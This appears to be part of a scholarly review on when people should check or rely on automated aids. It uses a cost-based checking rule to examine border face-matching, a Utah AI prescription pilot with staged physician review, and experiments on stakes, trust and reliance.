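Coleman's trustor either trusts or declines. An officer with a "match" on her screen can also check it. Checking costs Cv whether the match is right or wrong, and accepting a wrong match costs Ca. If a check always reveals the truth, an officer who checks pays Cv and never pays Ca. An officer who accepts without checking pays nothing when the match is right and Ca when it is wrong, or (1 − p)Ca on average. Accepting unchecked is therefore cheaper if

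(1 − p)Ca < Cv,

which is the same as

p > 1 − Cv/Ca.

The right side is the trust threshold, which also follows from Coleman's rule. An officer who skips the check gains Cv if the match is right. If it is wrong, she loses Ca but still saves Cv by not checking, so her net loss is Ca − Cv. Substituting Cv for G and Ca − Cv for L in Coleman's inequality gives the same threshold.

Lai and colleagues state the checking rule in their companion paper without deriving it. They credit the idea to *Trust in decision aids*, which Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman presented in 1998 at a symposium on command and control. They say the 1998 paper treats trust in a preferred action as the probability that the action will succeed. They write this as P(Accept), meaning the probability that accepting is correct, not how often the officer accepts.

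Suppose a check costs 1 unit and the officer thinks a match is 90 percent likely to be right.

| | Wrong acceptance costs 20 | Wrong acceptance costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust threshold | 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 | 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 |
| Average cost of accepting unchecked | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Cost of checking | 1 | 1 |
| Cheaper choice | Check | Accept |

She believes the same thing about the matcher in both columns, yet she should rely on it in one and check it in the other. So an experimenter who raised the stakes and saw more checking could not conclude that trust had fallen. Only experiments can show whether people actually respond to stakes in this way.

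The loss from checking matters just as much. If a long queue raises it from 1 to 3 while the loss from a wrong acceptance stays at 20, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.85, and the same officer should now accept. An officer who doubts the software but waves people through at busy times may be acting sensibly.

At the invented airport, where only 1 of 97,903 "match" answers was wrong, checking every match is worthwhile only if a missed impostor does more harm than 97,903 checks. At half a minute per check, officers would spend more than 800 hours for every impostor they caught. Fewer than 5 percent of the "no match" answers were right, so treating those travellers as impostors without a check would make sense only if a check did more than 95 percent as much harm as wrongly stopping a genuine traveller. Real procedures are consistent with this rule, since they let matches through and send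 failed matches for inspection.

This assumes that the share of impostors stays the same, but more might come if they learned that nobody checks matches. Ten times as many impostors would make wrong matches about ten times as common, even with the same software.

### Imperfect checks and other people's costs

Few real checks are perfect, and an officer comparing a face with a passport photograph will sometimes let an impostor past. Suppose a check catches a wrong match only with probability d. The benefit of checking shrinks accordingly, and the threshold becomes

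1 − Cv/(d × Ca).

With Cv = 1 and Ca = 20, the trust needed to justify accepting an output unchecked falls from 0.95 if checks catch every error to 0.90 if they catch half. A weaker check is therefore a reason to rely on the machine more, even though the machine is no better. An officer who trusts the matcher at exactly 0.90 would be indifferent between accepting its output and checking it. But checks can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and if there is even a small chance that she will wrongly reject a genuine traveller after checking, accepting becomes the better choice.

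The officer could also reject the match without checking it. If p is the chance that the traveller is genuine and wrongly rejecting him costs Cr, this costs pCr on average, which is less than the cost of checking, Cv, when p is below Cv/Cr. With Cv = 1, Cr = 5 and Ca = 20, and again assuming perfect checks, she should reject when p is below 0.20, check when it is between 0.20 and 0.95, and accept when it is above 0.95. Much of what looks like distrust in practice probably falls into the wide middle range, where a person takes the output seriously but wants to confirm it.

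It is less clear whose losses belong in the formula, since most of the harm from a missed impostor falls on the public. If the officer counts only 2 units of a harm that is really 20, she will use a threshold of 0.50 where the public would want 0.95. She would then check far too little even if her trust were perfectly calibrated, so training her to judge the matcher more accurately would not fix the problem. Holding her responsible for missed impostors might, though too heavy a penalty would make her check too much.

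In practice, the rule's biggest omission is probably what the officer learns from checking. The rule counts only a check's effect on the present case, as if she already knew p, but each check also gives her evidence of how good the matcher is. If she stops checking, she may never find out that the matcher has got worse, so some checks are worth making even when p seems comfortably above the threshold.

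### Misplaced trust

Trust is misplaced when a person believes the machine's reliability is above the threshold but it is actually below, or the reverse. In the cases below, a check carries a loss of 1 and a wrong acceptance a loss of 20, so the threshold is 0.95.

| Believed reliability | Actual reliability | What the officer does | Better choice | Average cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
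| 0.97 | 0.90 | Accepts | Check | 1.0 |
| 0.96 | 0.94 | Accepts | Check | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | Checks | Accept | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | Checks | Check | None |

A study that scores people on calibration alone would rank the officer in the last row lowest of the four, even though her poor calibration causes her no loss. That result depends on the stakes. If the loss from a wrong acceptance were only 10, the threshold would be 0.90 and her checks would waste time.

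Trust can become misplaced in the same way without any change in the person or the machine. Suppose an officer believes a matcher is right 90 percent of the time, but it is right only 82 percent of the time. If a wrong acceptance carries a loss of 5, the threshold is 0.80 and she is right to accept. If the loss rises to 8, the threshold rises to 0.875. This is above the matcher's real accuracy but below what she believes it to be, so she keeps accepting its output and now over-relies on it. Moving a machine from a low-stakes job to a somewhat more serious one could easily create this problem, because its users would see no sign of it in the machine's performance.

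### How Lai and colleagues connect risk, trust and bias

In their 2020 papers, Lai and colleagues try to combine all of this in one model. In their account of a checkpoint, the matcher's error rates vary with a traveller's year of birth, gender, ethnicity, glasses, beard and moustache. The errors create a risk, which affects how much the operator trusts the matcher. The operator's own bias, a broad category that includes training, inexperience and opinions about AI, also affects her trust. She can then adjust the matcher, for instance by changing how close a resemblance counts as a match. This changes the risk and her trust, and the cycle repeats.

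The risk for people born in the 1930s is printed as 0.2092 instead of 0.0328 because the two error rates were swapped. With the same 10 to 1 weighting, the risk for the whole database is 0.0951. The printed figure therefore makes travellers born in the 1930s seem more than twice as risky as average, when they are about a third as risky. In a model where risk drives trust, an operator who believed the printed figure would lose trust in the matcher for the wrong people.

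The companion paper by Lai and colleagues improves the formula by including the share of genuine travellers, which they set at 90 percent. It repeats the swap and prints 0.02188, where the correct figure is 0.01992. The swap makes little difference this time because only one traveller in ten is an impostor, which nearly cancels the 10 to 1 costs and gives the two error rates almost equal weight.

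Adding the risks for all six attributes is harder to defend because it counts the same errors repeatedly. If both types of error have a weight of 1, the risks for a white man born in the 1950s with a moustache but no beard or glasses sum to 0.51, although each of his six groups has a risk below 0.10. The total is therefore not the chance of an error, and an operator cannot use it to decide how much to trust a match.

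Lai and colleagues state the checking rule but never apply it to their matcher. If 90 percent of travellers are genuine, the error rates in their table imply that about 1 in 7,300 matches would be wrong for people born in the 1930s, against about 1 in 700 for people born in the 1980s. If preventing one wrong acceptance is worth up to 1,000 checks, the officer should accept matches for the older group unchecked and check every match for the younger one, so a single level of trust in the matcher would be wrong for one of them.

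The two papers also use two ideas of trust, the risks a trustor takes and the probability she assigns to success. The checking rule shows how they are related and that they can't be the same thing. Assume that a check costs 1 and a wrong acceptance costs 20. An officer who puts p at 0.96 accepts unchecked and expects an average loss of 0.8. One who puts p at 0.99 also accepts but expects an average loss of only 0.2, so she trusts the matcher more and takes less risk. Nobody who follows the rule accepts an expected loss greater than the cost of a check, however trusting she is. But the largest harm she is willing to leave unchecked does grow with trust. It is Cv/(1 − p), which is 25 for the officer at 0.96 and 100 for the one at 0.99. If trust means risk-taking, this seems a better measure of it than average loss.

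Lai and colleagues claim in a single sentence that declining trust can increase bias, but they cite no evidence for this and did not measure operators' trust. Their measure of the "bias of trust", baseline trust minus later trust, would not have tested the claim, because it leaves out how reliable the machine is. Suppose an officer's trust in a matcher falls from 0.97 to 0.93 when the threshold is 0.95. If the matcher's true reliability is 0.90, her loss of trust has corrected a mistake, and if it is 0.98, her loss of trust has created one. The measure is 0.04 in both cases. The companion paper's concept of trustworthiness would account for reliability, but the paper's formula for bias does not use it. A proper test would change people's trust and count their wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

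### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of decreasing physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 more patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a monthly sample of 10 percent, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports one physician at the first stage and weekly samples at the last.

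The first stage fits the rule for cases where p is unknown and could be well below the threshold. The choice of task also keeps Ca low, because the AI can select only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin and does not handle severe acne. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, covers conditions such as diabetes and depression, where a mistake could do far more harm. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians in that pilot check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. More checking for higher stakes is consistent with the rule, although a renewal is also an easier decision than a first prescription.

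Nolla Health may move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI 95 percent of the time, no serious adverse events occur and the state approves in writing. As a threshold for accepting prescriptions unchecked, 95 percent makes sense if a wrong prescription is twenty times as bad as the burden of reviewing one. That may be about right for an acne cream. But agreement is only a rough measure of correctness, because two good physicians can prefer different creams, and a physician who sees the AI's choice first may go along with it. The number of cases is also small. If physicians agreed in 95 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent.

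The condition about serious events covers rare mistakes that would be much worse than twenty reviews, but 100 patients are too few to show much about how often these happen. Even if none of the 100 came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. If a serious event were as bad as 1,000 reviews, the AI would have to avoid serious events in more than 99.9 percent of cases, and showing this with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 patients without a single event.

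Reviewing cases afterwards makes little sense under the simple rule, since it uses a physician's time after the prescription has gone out. It is useful mainly for learning how good the AI is without making patients wait. A physician may also catch a mistake before the cream has done much harm.

The state has also addressed part of the problem of whose costs count. The company saves money when physicians check less, and patients suffer if the AI is wrong. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. If injured patients sue, this puts some of Ca back on the company, which saves Cv.

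The 10 percent sample is the furthest from the rule. When cases all look alike, the rule never recommends checking only some, because either every check is worth making or none is. Sampling is sensible only because p is uncertain and could change, for example if the company updated its software or different patients began to use the app. Even then, physicians may take a while to notice a change. Suppose the AI writes 500 prescriptions a month and physicians review 50 of them. If agreement fell from 96 to 90 percent, they would expect to disagree with 5 prescriptions instead of 2. But even if agreement were still 96 percent, they would disagree with 5 or more in about one month in twenty by chance, so a single bad month would be weak evidence of a decline.

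## Do people rely less on a machine when more is at stake?

Under the cost rule, an officer should compare more faces by eye when a missed impostor would do more harm, if nothing else changes. Experiments conflict on whether people behave this way. In most experiments where participants could check the machine or do the work themselves, they relied on it less when the risk was higher. In others, participants rated the machine as more trustworthy under threat, or followed a robot that had just guided them badly. Much of the conflict arises because researchers changed other things along with the stakes.

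### Making a mistake matter in a laboratory

Participants in laboratory studies often lose nothing when a machine makes a mistake, as Jacovi and colleagues complained. Someone who thinks poorly of the machine may still follow it, because checking is tedious and its mistakes do not hurt them. Researchers cannot expose people to serious harm, so they have to make participants feel a risk that is not real.

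The cheapest way to raise the stakes in an experiment is to use a cover story. For example, participants choose a route for a military convoy and read that insurgents may attack it. Researchers can make the imagined harm as large as they like, but participants may not feel that anything is at stake.

Paying participants for performance gives them something of their own to lose, but the sums are small and matter more to some people than to others. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, point out that risking $10 is a bigger decision for a destitute student than for a wealthy person. They offered 106 online participants a bonus of up to $1 a round. Only 55 ranked money as their main motive, and the rest split almost evenly between saving time and having fun.

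Researchers can also raise the stakes by threatening to take up more of participants' time. In 2020, Sato and colleagues had 40 people use a simple flight simulator and told half of them that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. This group rated the risk at 44 on average, on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30 in the group that was not warned. The difference is large, but having to repeat an experiment is much less serious than a crash.

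Researchers often do not impose the loss they threaten. Sato and colleagues did not make anyone repeat the experiment, and Robinette and colleagues paid everyone the full bonus. This does not matter if participants believed the threat when they made their decisions, but people who take part in many experiments may learn not to believe such threats.

### A ramp at two heights

Virtual reality can make a mistake frightening without making it dangerous. Hoesterey and Onnasch (2023) had participants wear a headset and walk around a real room while seeing a station on another planet. Objects called information clouds moved through tall transparent masts. When one froze, the participant rode to it in a capsule, extended a ramp, walked out and reset it by hand.

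Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp, and each required a different protective alloy. Before stepping out, the participant had to identify the condition from up to four readings, such as temperature and radiation, and mix the right alloy. The ramp cracked if the alloy was wrong, and anyone who did not hurry back fell for a second and a half before the picture faded to white.

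The ramp was either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, and all 65 participants worked at both heights in alternating blocks. For 31 of them, an information aid narrowed the six harmful conditions to three, so they still needed the readings to finish the diagnosis. The other 34 had a decision aid that named the exact condition and the liquids to mix. They could skip the readings, although the researchers had told everyone to verify the aid for their own safety. Both aids were always right.

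Participants rated the high ramp as clearly riskier, but they trusted the aid equally at both heights. Users of the decision aid did check more of the relevant readings at 70 metres, and their average trial took 42.6 seconds, compared with 38.7 at the lower height. Users of the information aid checked about as much at either height. They could not complete the task without the readings, so the experiment's design produced some of the contrast between the two groups.

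This is what the cost rule recommends, since the aid was no less reliable at 70 metres but a fall would have been worse.

Even at a height of 70 metres, users of the decision aid checked less than users of the information aid. They also checked less and less over the session, mainly at the low ramp. Everyone's sense of risk faded too, especially at the high ramp. Hoesterey and Onnasch expect risk to have less effect on checking as people get used to the danger. A border officer who works at the same booth for years has far longer to get used to the risk than these participants had.

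People are probably less careful than this experiment suggests. The three participants who relied on the aid most never checked a reading, and Hoesterey and Onnasch removed them as outliers for ignoring the instruction to verify. That instruction also mentioned safety, which participants may have remembered more readily when looking down from 70 metres. Each extra check took a few seconds and caught nothing because the aid never erred, so the experiment can't show whether higher stakes would have led people to follow wrong advice less often.

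### Drivers in the rain

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that trust fell as well as reliance. They studied 40 people in a driving simulator with conditional automation, which drives the car by itself for stretches. During these stretches the driver may do something else, but must take over when the system asks and is still responsible for noticing certain failures. Drivers in the experiment could watch YouTube on a tablet.

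All the drivers first drove 33 kilometres of motorway in sunshine. The second drive was on the same road, but the researchers added heavy rain and poor visibility and made the car swerve slightly towards the lane marking four times. They also told the drivers that half their fee depended on how well they drove, although everyone received the full fee.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
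| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Average number of manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Drivers may well do so, but a car that drifts towards the next lane also gives them a reason to think it less reliable, and heavy rain may make them doubt its sensors. Only the threat to the fee raised the cost of a mistake without giving them any information about the car.

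The timing of the questions makes this problem worse. The researchers asked for a trust rating 10 seconds and 90 seconds after each swerve, so all eight ratings in the high-risk drive came shortly after the car had swerved. Drivers also took control two more times on average than they had in sunshine, but grabbing the wheel at half the swerves would be enough to produce that increase.

Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker reviewed research on risk and trust in automation. They distinguish the risk in a situation from relational risk, which comes from depending on a particular trustee. They report that situational risk affects behaviour, while people who perceive more relational risk trust much less. Both experiments fit this pattern. A higher ramp made the situation more dangerous but gave people no reason to doubt the aid, and only checking changed. The high-risk drive combined a more dangerous road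 with a worse car, and both trust and reliance fell.

Everyone also did the drives in the same order. Ebinger and colleagues reply that trust usually grows with use, so the order should have raised trust in the second drive and worked against their result. This is a good argument about trust but a weaker one about the video, since a driver may watch less of it in the second 15 minutes just because she is bored.

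A third drive shows how swerving alone can affect trust. The researchers restored normal conditions, put no money at stake and had the car swerve right into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Half the drivers experienced these failures early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by 31 percent on average after an early failure and by 35 percent after a late one, a difference that could easily be chance. Drivers who experienced the failures early watched the road more at first, then returned to the video as the car drove well again. Their trust also recovered, but more slowly than it had fallen.

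Trust had fallen by about as much, 34 percent, between the sunny drive and the rainy one. The comparison is rough because the swerves in the third drive were much stronger. Even so, most of the fall in trust in the rain could have come from the way the car drove, and very little from what the drivers stood to lose.

### What people do with a robot they no longer trust

People may also be more likely to act on their distrust when the stakes are higher. Robinette and colleagues ran two online experiments in which participants had to find the exit of a simulated office building in two rounds. Before each round, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. Good robots went straight to the exit, while bad ones took a long detour or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

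In the first experiment, people earned a $1 bonus for exiting quickly, but the bonus shrank to nothing by the 90th second. In the second, 129 people saw an emergency announced on screen and had to get out within 60 seconds to "survive".

| | Bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in the first round | 85% | 70% |
| Fall in reported trust after bad guidance | 53% | 53% |
| Chose the robot again after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
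| Chose the robot again after bad guidance | 70% | 52% |

The same loss of trust went with quite different behaviour when the stakes differed. When only a bonus was at stake, most people kept using a robot that had failed them, including 20 who did not say they trusted it. Twelve of these 20 said they were curious. In the simulated emergency, about half stopped using the robot. Robinette and colleagues suspect that small bonuses are a poor way to create risk. If so, the prospect of losing a bonus affected people less than a death they knew was simulated.

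The cost rule cannot explain this difference. In the bonus experiment, the researchers told participants that people with a good robot typically earned about $1, those with a bad one nothing, and those without a robot about 50 cents. On those figures, the robot is worth having if the probability that it is good is above one half. The threshold is the same in the emergency, where participants read that people with a good robot typically survived, those with a bad one typically did not, and about half of those without a robot survived. Higher stakes raise the threshold when there is a safe alternative at a fixed cost, such as a check. Here the alternative was to search alone, which was also a gamble, and higher stakes increased the potential loss from searching alone as much as from following the robot.

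Either people cared more about choosing well when their "lives" depended on it, or another difference between the experiments explains the result. In the emergency experiment, the robot had waving arms and a sign, the instructions described a building instead of a maze, and the time limit was shorter. People who followed a robot that needed 90 seconds to find the exit lost the bonus in one experiment and their "lives" in the other.

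Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, varied risk within a single experiment. Eighty-eight people performed a flight task while a warning system helped them with a second task. The system was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time, and its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. The researchers told the high-risk group that they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they performed poorly.

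Researchers on alarms use "compliance" to mean acting on a warning, and "reliance" in a narrow sense to mean leaving things alone while the system is silent. Chancey and Handley found that the rate of false alarms affected compliance. They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of this effect occurred through trust. Across all participants, trust accounted for some of the effect.

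They also separately examined people's opinions of the system's performance, how it worked and what it was for, the three bases of trust that Lee and See describe. Opinions about what the system was for accounted for part of the effect of false alarms on compliance, but only in the high-risk group. Opinions about how it worked played a similar role for reliance in the narrow sense, again only under high risk.

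These results suggest that people act on some of their opinions about a machine only when mistakes have consequences for them. Earlier studies by Bustamante in 2009 and by Wiczorek and Manzey in 2010 fit this idea. Neither study varied risk, and in both, the machine's errors changed what people did, but not through their trust. The evidence is still limited, partly because Chancey and Handley measured trust instead of changing it, so their analysis cannot establish that trust caused the behaviour. The sample of 88 people, split by risk and by type of error, is also small for showing that an effect exists under high risk and not under low risk.

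### When the alternative is another adviser

Ezer and colleagues came closest to testing the cost rule in a 2008 experiment that varied both the cost of an error and the cost of checking. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 did a counting task in which they could accept an imperfect aid's answer or count for themselves. When errors cost more, participants accepted fewer answers without counting, and the younger group adjusted more than the older one. Overall, participants relied on the aid too little.

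They also report that people relied on the aid more when checking became cheaper. Under the cost rule, people should rely on it less in that case, because a cheaper check is worth making more often. Unless this is a wording error, participants responded sensibly to the cost of errors but not to the cost of checking.

The evidence from travel is less consistent. In 2010, Perkins and colleagues had people plan routes with an automatic aid, and those who were told about hazards along the way relied on it less. However, Ebinger and colleagues cite research in which people were no less likely to follow navigation suggestions in riskier situations. They also describe a driving game in which burning cars and corpses on the road led players to take over from the car more often. This last result is hard to interpret, because a corpse on the road is upsetting whether or not it raises the stakes of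 trusting the car.

In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) asked 40 people to choose a convoy route using an automated map and advice from a human. When attacks were more likely, participants followed the human less. Lyons and Stokes suggest that people relied more on the map, although participants reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each.

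This may have little to do with a preference for machines. In the high-risk condition, the human gave no reasons and always recommended a route that conflicted with the record of past attacks. A careful person would have relied on that record whether it came from a computer or was printed on paper.

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (*In Automation We Trust?*, 2016) criticise that experiment for its small sample and the uneven quality of the human's advice. They gave 126 students a similar task, in which a map recommended one route and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who felt more at risk trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map was no different.

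The two findings are hard to compare, although Pearson and colleagues treat theirs as contradicting the earlier one. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and recorded which advice people followed. Pearson and colleagues gave everyone the same task and asked afterwards how risky it had felt and how much they trusted each source. A student who had sent a convoy down a route with a record of bombs, on the officer's advice, might well have felt at risk because she had trusted him. Ratings collected after the choice cannot show whether risk produced the trust or the trust produced the sense of risk.

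In Sato and colleagues' experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a moving target inside a square, while a warning system that was right 70 percent of the time helped them watch four gauges. The threat to repeat the experiment did not clearly change where they looked or how well they performed. When the joystick task became harder, their ratings of the warning system's performance fell from 46 to 43 without the threat and rose from 45 to 48 with it, but these changes are small and may not be real.

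The threat of having to repeat the experiment may have left checking unchanged because it applied to both tasks. Looking at the gauges more often could help a participant avoid a repeat, but it also increased her risk of losing the target, which would have meant repeating the experiment anyway.

| Experiment | How the researchers raised the risk | What else differed | What people could do instead of relying on the machine | Reliance on the machine under higher risk |
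|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoesterey and Onnasch | A higher ramp | Little | Check the readings | Lower, mainly with the decision aid |
| Ezer and colleagues | Costlier errors | Little | Count for themselves | Lower |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Rain, swerves and a threatened fee | The car drove worse | Watch the road or take over | Lower |
| Robinette and colleagues | A simulated emergency instead of a bonus | The robot, the wording and the time limit | Search alone | Lower at first and after bad guidance |
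| Sato and colleagues | A threat to repeat the experiment | Little | Watch the gauges, at the expense of the other task | No clear change |
| Lyons and Stokes | More likely attacks | The human's advice conflicted with the record | Follow the human | Perhaps higher |

What people could do instead of relying on the machine explains most of the conflict between these findings. When they could check the machine and had attention to spare, higher stakes made them rely on it less. When the alternative was an adviser who looked worse than the machine, higher stakes gave them a reason to choose the machine. Similarly, Wisniewski and colleagues point out that a driver who sees danger on her usual route has more reason to follow her navigation system. The best evidence that higher stakes reduce reliance comes from Hoesterey and Onnasch and from Ezer and colleagues, who made the consequences of an error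 more serious without making the machine look worse. However, they tested fewer than 100 people in total.

### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known result in this area seems to contradict all of this. Robinette and four colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the simulated mazes, staged an emergency in a real building (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room without knowing the purpose of the experiment. There they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles.

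The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs.

Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that all 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot out. Thirteen had seen it find the conference room efficiently, and thirteen had seen it wander. The other 16 volunteers met robots that behaved worse. Some robots broke down on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteers so. During the emergency, others directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Wagner reports that most of the volunteers followed the robot, and according to Georgia Tech some did so even when it pointed to the dark room.

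The researchers had expected people to abandon a robot that had already failed, as about half had done in the simulated emergency. They suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that following it was part of the experiment. The first of these has some support, because Wagner reports that the volunteers rated the emergency low for realism.

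He also reports that few of them noticed the exit sign. Those who missed it could not weigh it against the robot, and may have followed the robot because they had no other idea where to go. In any case, following the robot was not obviously a mistake for the first 26. It had been bad at finding a conference room, but that is little evidence of whether it could find a fire exit, and the exit it pointed to was real. The people who headed for a dark, blocked room are better evidence of over-reliance, but there were only a few of them.

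The experiment cannot show whether danger made people rely on the robot more or less, because nobody had to choose an exit in calm conditions. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) has the same limitation. Researchers set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95 percent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers compared individuals with groups and one robot design with another, but did not compare an emergency with an ordinary walk out of the building.

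Checking is also dangerous in a fire, unlike on the ramp, because it can mean standing in a smoky hallway to compare two exits. If following a wrong robot and delaying to check it both become ten times as harmful, the cost rule gives the same threshold as before. On the virtual planet, nothing got worse while participants studied the readings, and at 70 metres users of the decision aid took about four seconds longer on each trial.

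## Do people who trust a machine more also rely on it more?

In Hoesterey and Onnasch's experiment on a virtual planet, people trusted the decision aid equally at both heights but checked it more at 70 metres. The experiment compared group averages, but a border agency might want to know which of its officers rely on the face matcher too much. A trust questionnaire would be an easy way to identify them if the officers with high scores were also the ones who skipped checks. The evidence so far suggests that high scorers are only slightly more likely to skip checks.

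### Measuring an attitude and an act

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort the many measures by which parts of Mayer and colleagues' model they capture. Only one of the model's six parts is trust itself. Kohn and colleagues complain that newcomers often write their own questions without validating them, and may measure a different part of the model than they intended.

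Researchers most often measure trust with a checklist that Jian and colleagues published in 2000, in which people rate 12 statements about trust and distrust from 1 to 7. Several of the statements are close to the ability, benevolence and integrity that Mayer and colleagues describe, so the checklist mixes trust with judgements of trustworthiness. Everett and colleagues complain that questionnaires often do this. A long questionnaire reduces the effect of an occasional careless answer, but people usually fill it in after the task, when their trust may already have changed. Researchers can follow these changes with single ratings during the task, like those Ebinger and colleagues took after each swerve. However, a single rating has no other answers to average out a careless one, and the question itself may remind a driver that the car can fail.

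Measures of reliance have gaps too.

| Measure | What researchers record | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the machine's | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
| Checking | How many readings or documents a person opens | Checks done by eye or in the head |
| Takeovers | How often a person overrides the machine or switches it off | The difference between a driver who watches closely and one who has stopped watching |
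| Gaze | How often and how long a person looks at the machine or its data | Looking without noticing, or looking away because another task is urgent |
| Money staked | How much a person lends or bets | A taste for gambling, or generosity |

### A correlation of 0.15

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that recorded both trust ratings and behaviour, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together.) An earlier version of the review, in Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports an average of 0.15, which means that differences in trust account for about 2 percent of the differences in reliance. If an agency picked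 two officers at random and guessed that the one with the higher trust score relied on the matcher more, it would be right about 55 percent of the time, assuming that both measures roughly follow a bell curve.

The average comes from 25 correlations in ten papers, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from only six people, so its true value could be slightly negative or close to 1. Weighting each correlation by its number of participants gives about 0.17, so the tiny samples don't explain why the link looks weak. The average may be a little too high, because one paper reported the value of a significant correlation but omitted that of a non-significant one.

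Two of the papers measured compliance (acting on the system's alarms) separately from reliance in the narrow sense (accepting its silence). In both, people with more trust were slightly more inclined to accept the silence and slightly less inclined to act on the alarms. The correlations are small and may be due to chance, but they suggest that a general trust score predicts so little partly because believing an alarm is different from believing a silence, a distinction much like the separate contracts that Jacovi and colleagues describe.

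Patton and Wickens also examined experiments in which researchers changed how reliable the machine was. Higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased reliance. The exact ratio should be treated with some caution because trust ratings and rates of use have no common unit. Still, the cost rule gives good reason to expect a similar pattern. Suppose an officer's threshold for relying on a matcher without checking it is 0.95. If a software update raises the matcher's reliability from 0.80 to 0.90, she should trust it more but keep checking as before. If a later update raises it from 0.94 to 0.96, her trust should hardly change, but she should stop checking.

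### Where people look

Trust seems to be more closely related to people's gaze than to whether they agree with the machine. Patton reports that people who trust a machine more tend to monitor it less, with an average correlation of −0.14. The correlation is −0.31 without one study in which participants had to choose to open extra information, which Patton considers a different kind of act from a quick glance. That distinction is reasonable, but the −0.31 comes from two studies with 41 people in total. This is very little support for Patton's suggestion that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

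*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), which combined three experiments, provides better evidence. People who thought more highly of the automation's performance looked at it less often, but their opinions of how it worked and what it was for were not linked to how often they looked. This makes sense if people look at a machine mainly to check whether it is still working, since a glance reveals little about its purpose.

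People also look at a machine less when they are busy, however much they trust it. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload grew, while their trust stayed the same. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under a higher workload looked at the automated task less and trusted the automation less. An agency that tracked its officers' eyes at the busiest hour could therefore easily mistake the effect of a heavy workload for trust in the software.

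### Trust in the machine and trust in oneself

In 1994 John Lee, who later wrote *Trust in automation* with See, and Neville Moray proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. They had studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could run it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Similarly, two officers might both rate their trust in the matcher at 80 out of 100, but one rates her own ability at 90 and compares every face herself, while the other rates hers at 60 and accepts the matcher's result. The second officer relies on the matcher far more, although both trust it equally. The cost rule supports the same conclusion, because an officer who expects to miss many impostors has less to gain from checking.

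Patton tested in three experiments whether people's use of automation depends on their trust in it and their self-confidence. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task. They used the automation more when they had higher trust and lower self-confidence. Making the work harder did not change how much they used it, but it had not changed their self-confidence either. In the second experiment, participants had to detect hostile ships, and the same relationship appeared. But Patton asked about trust and self-confidence only at the end, so participants may have inferred their trust from how much they had used the automation. In the third experiment, which used the same task, use varied with changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

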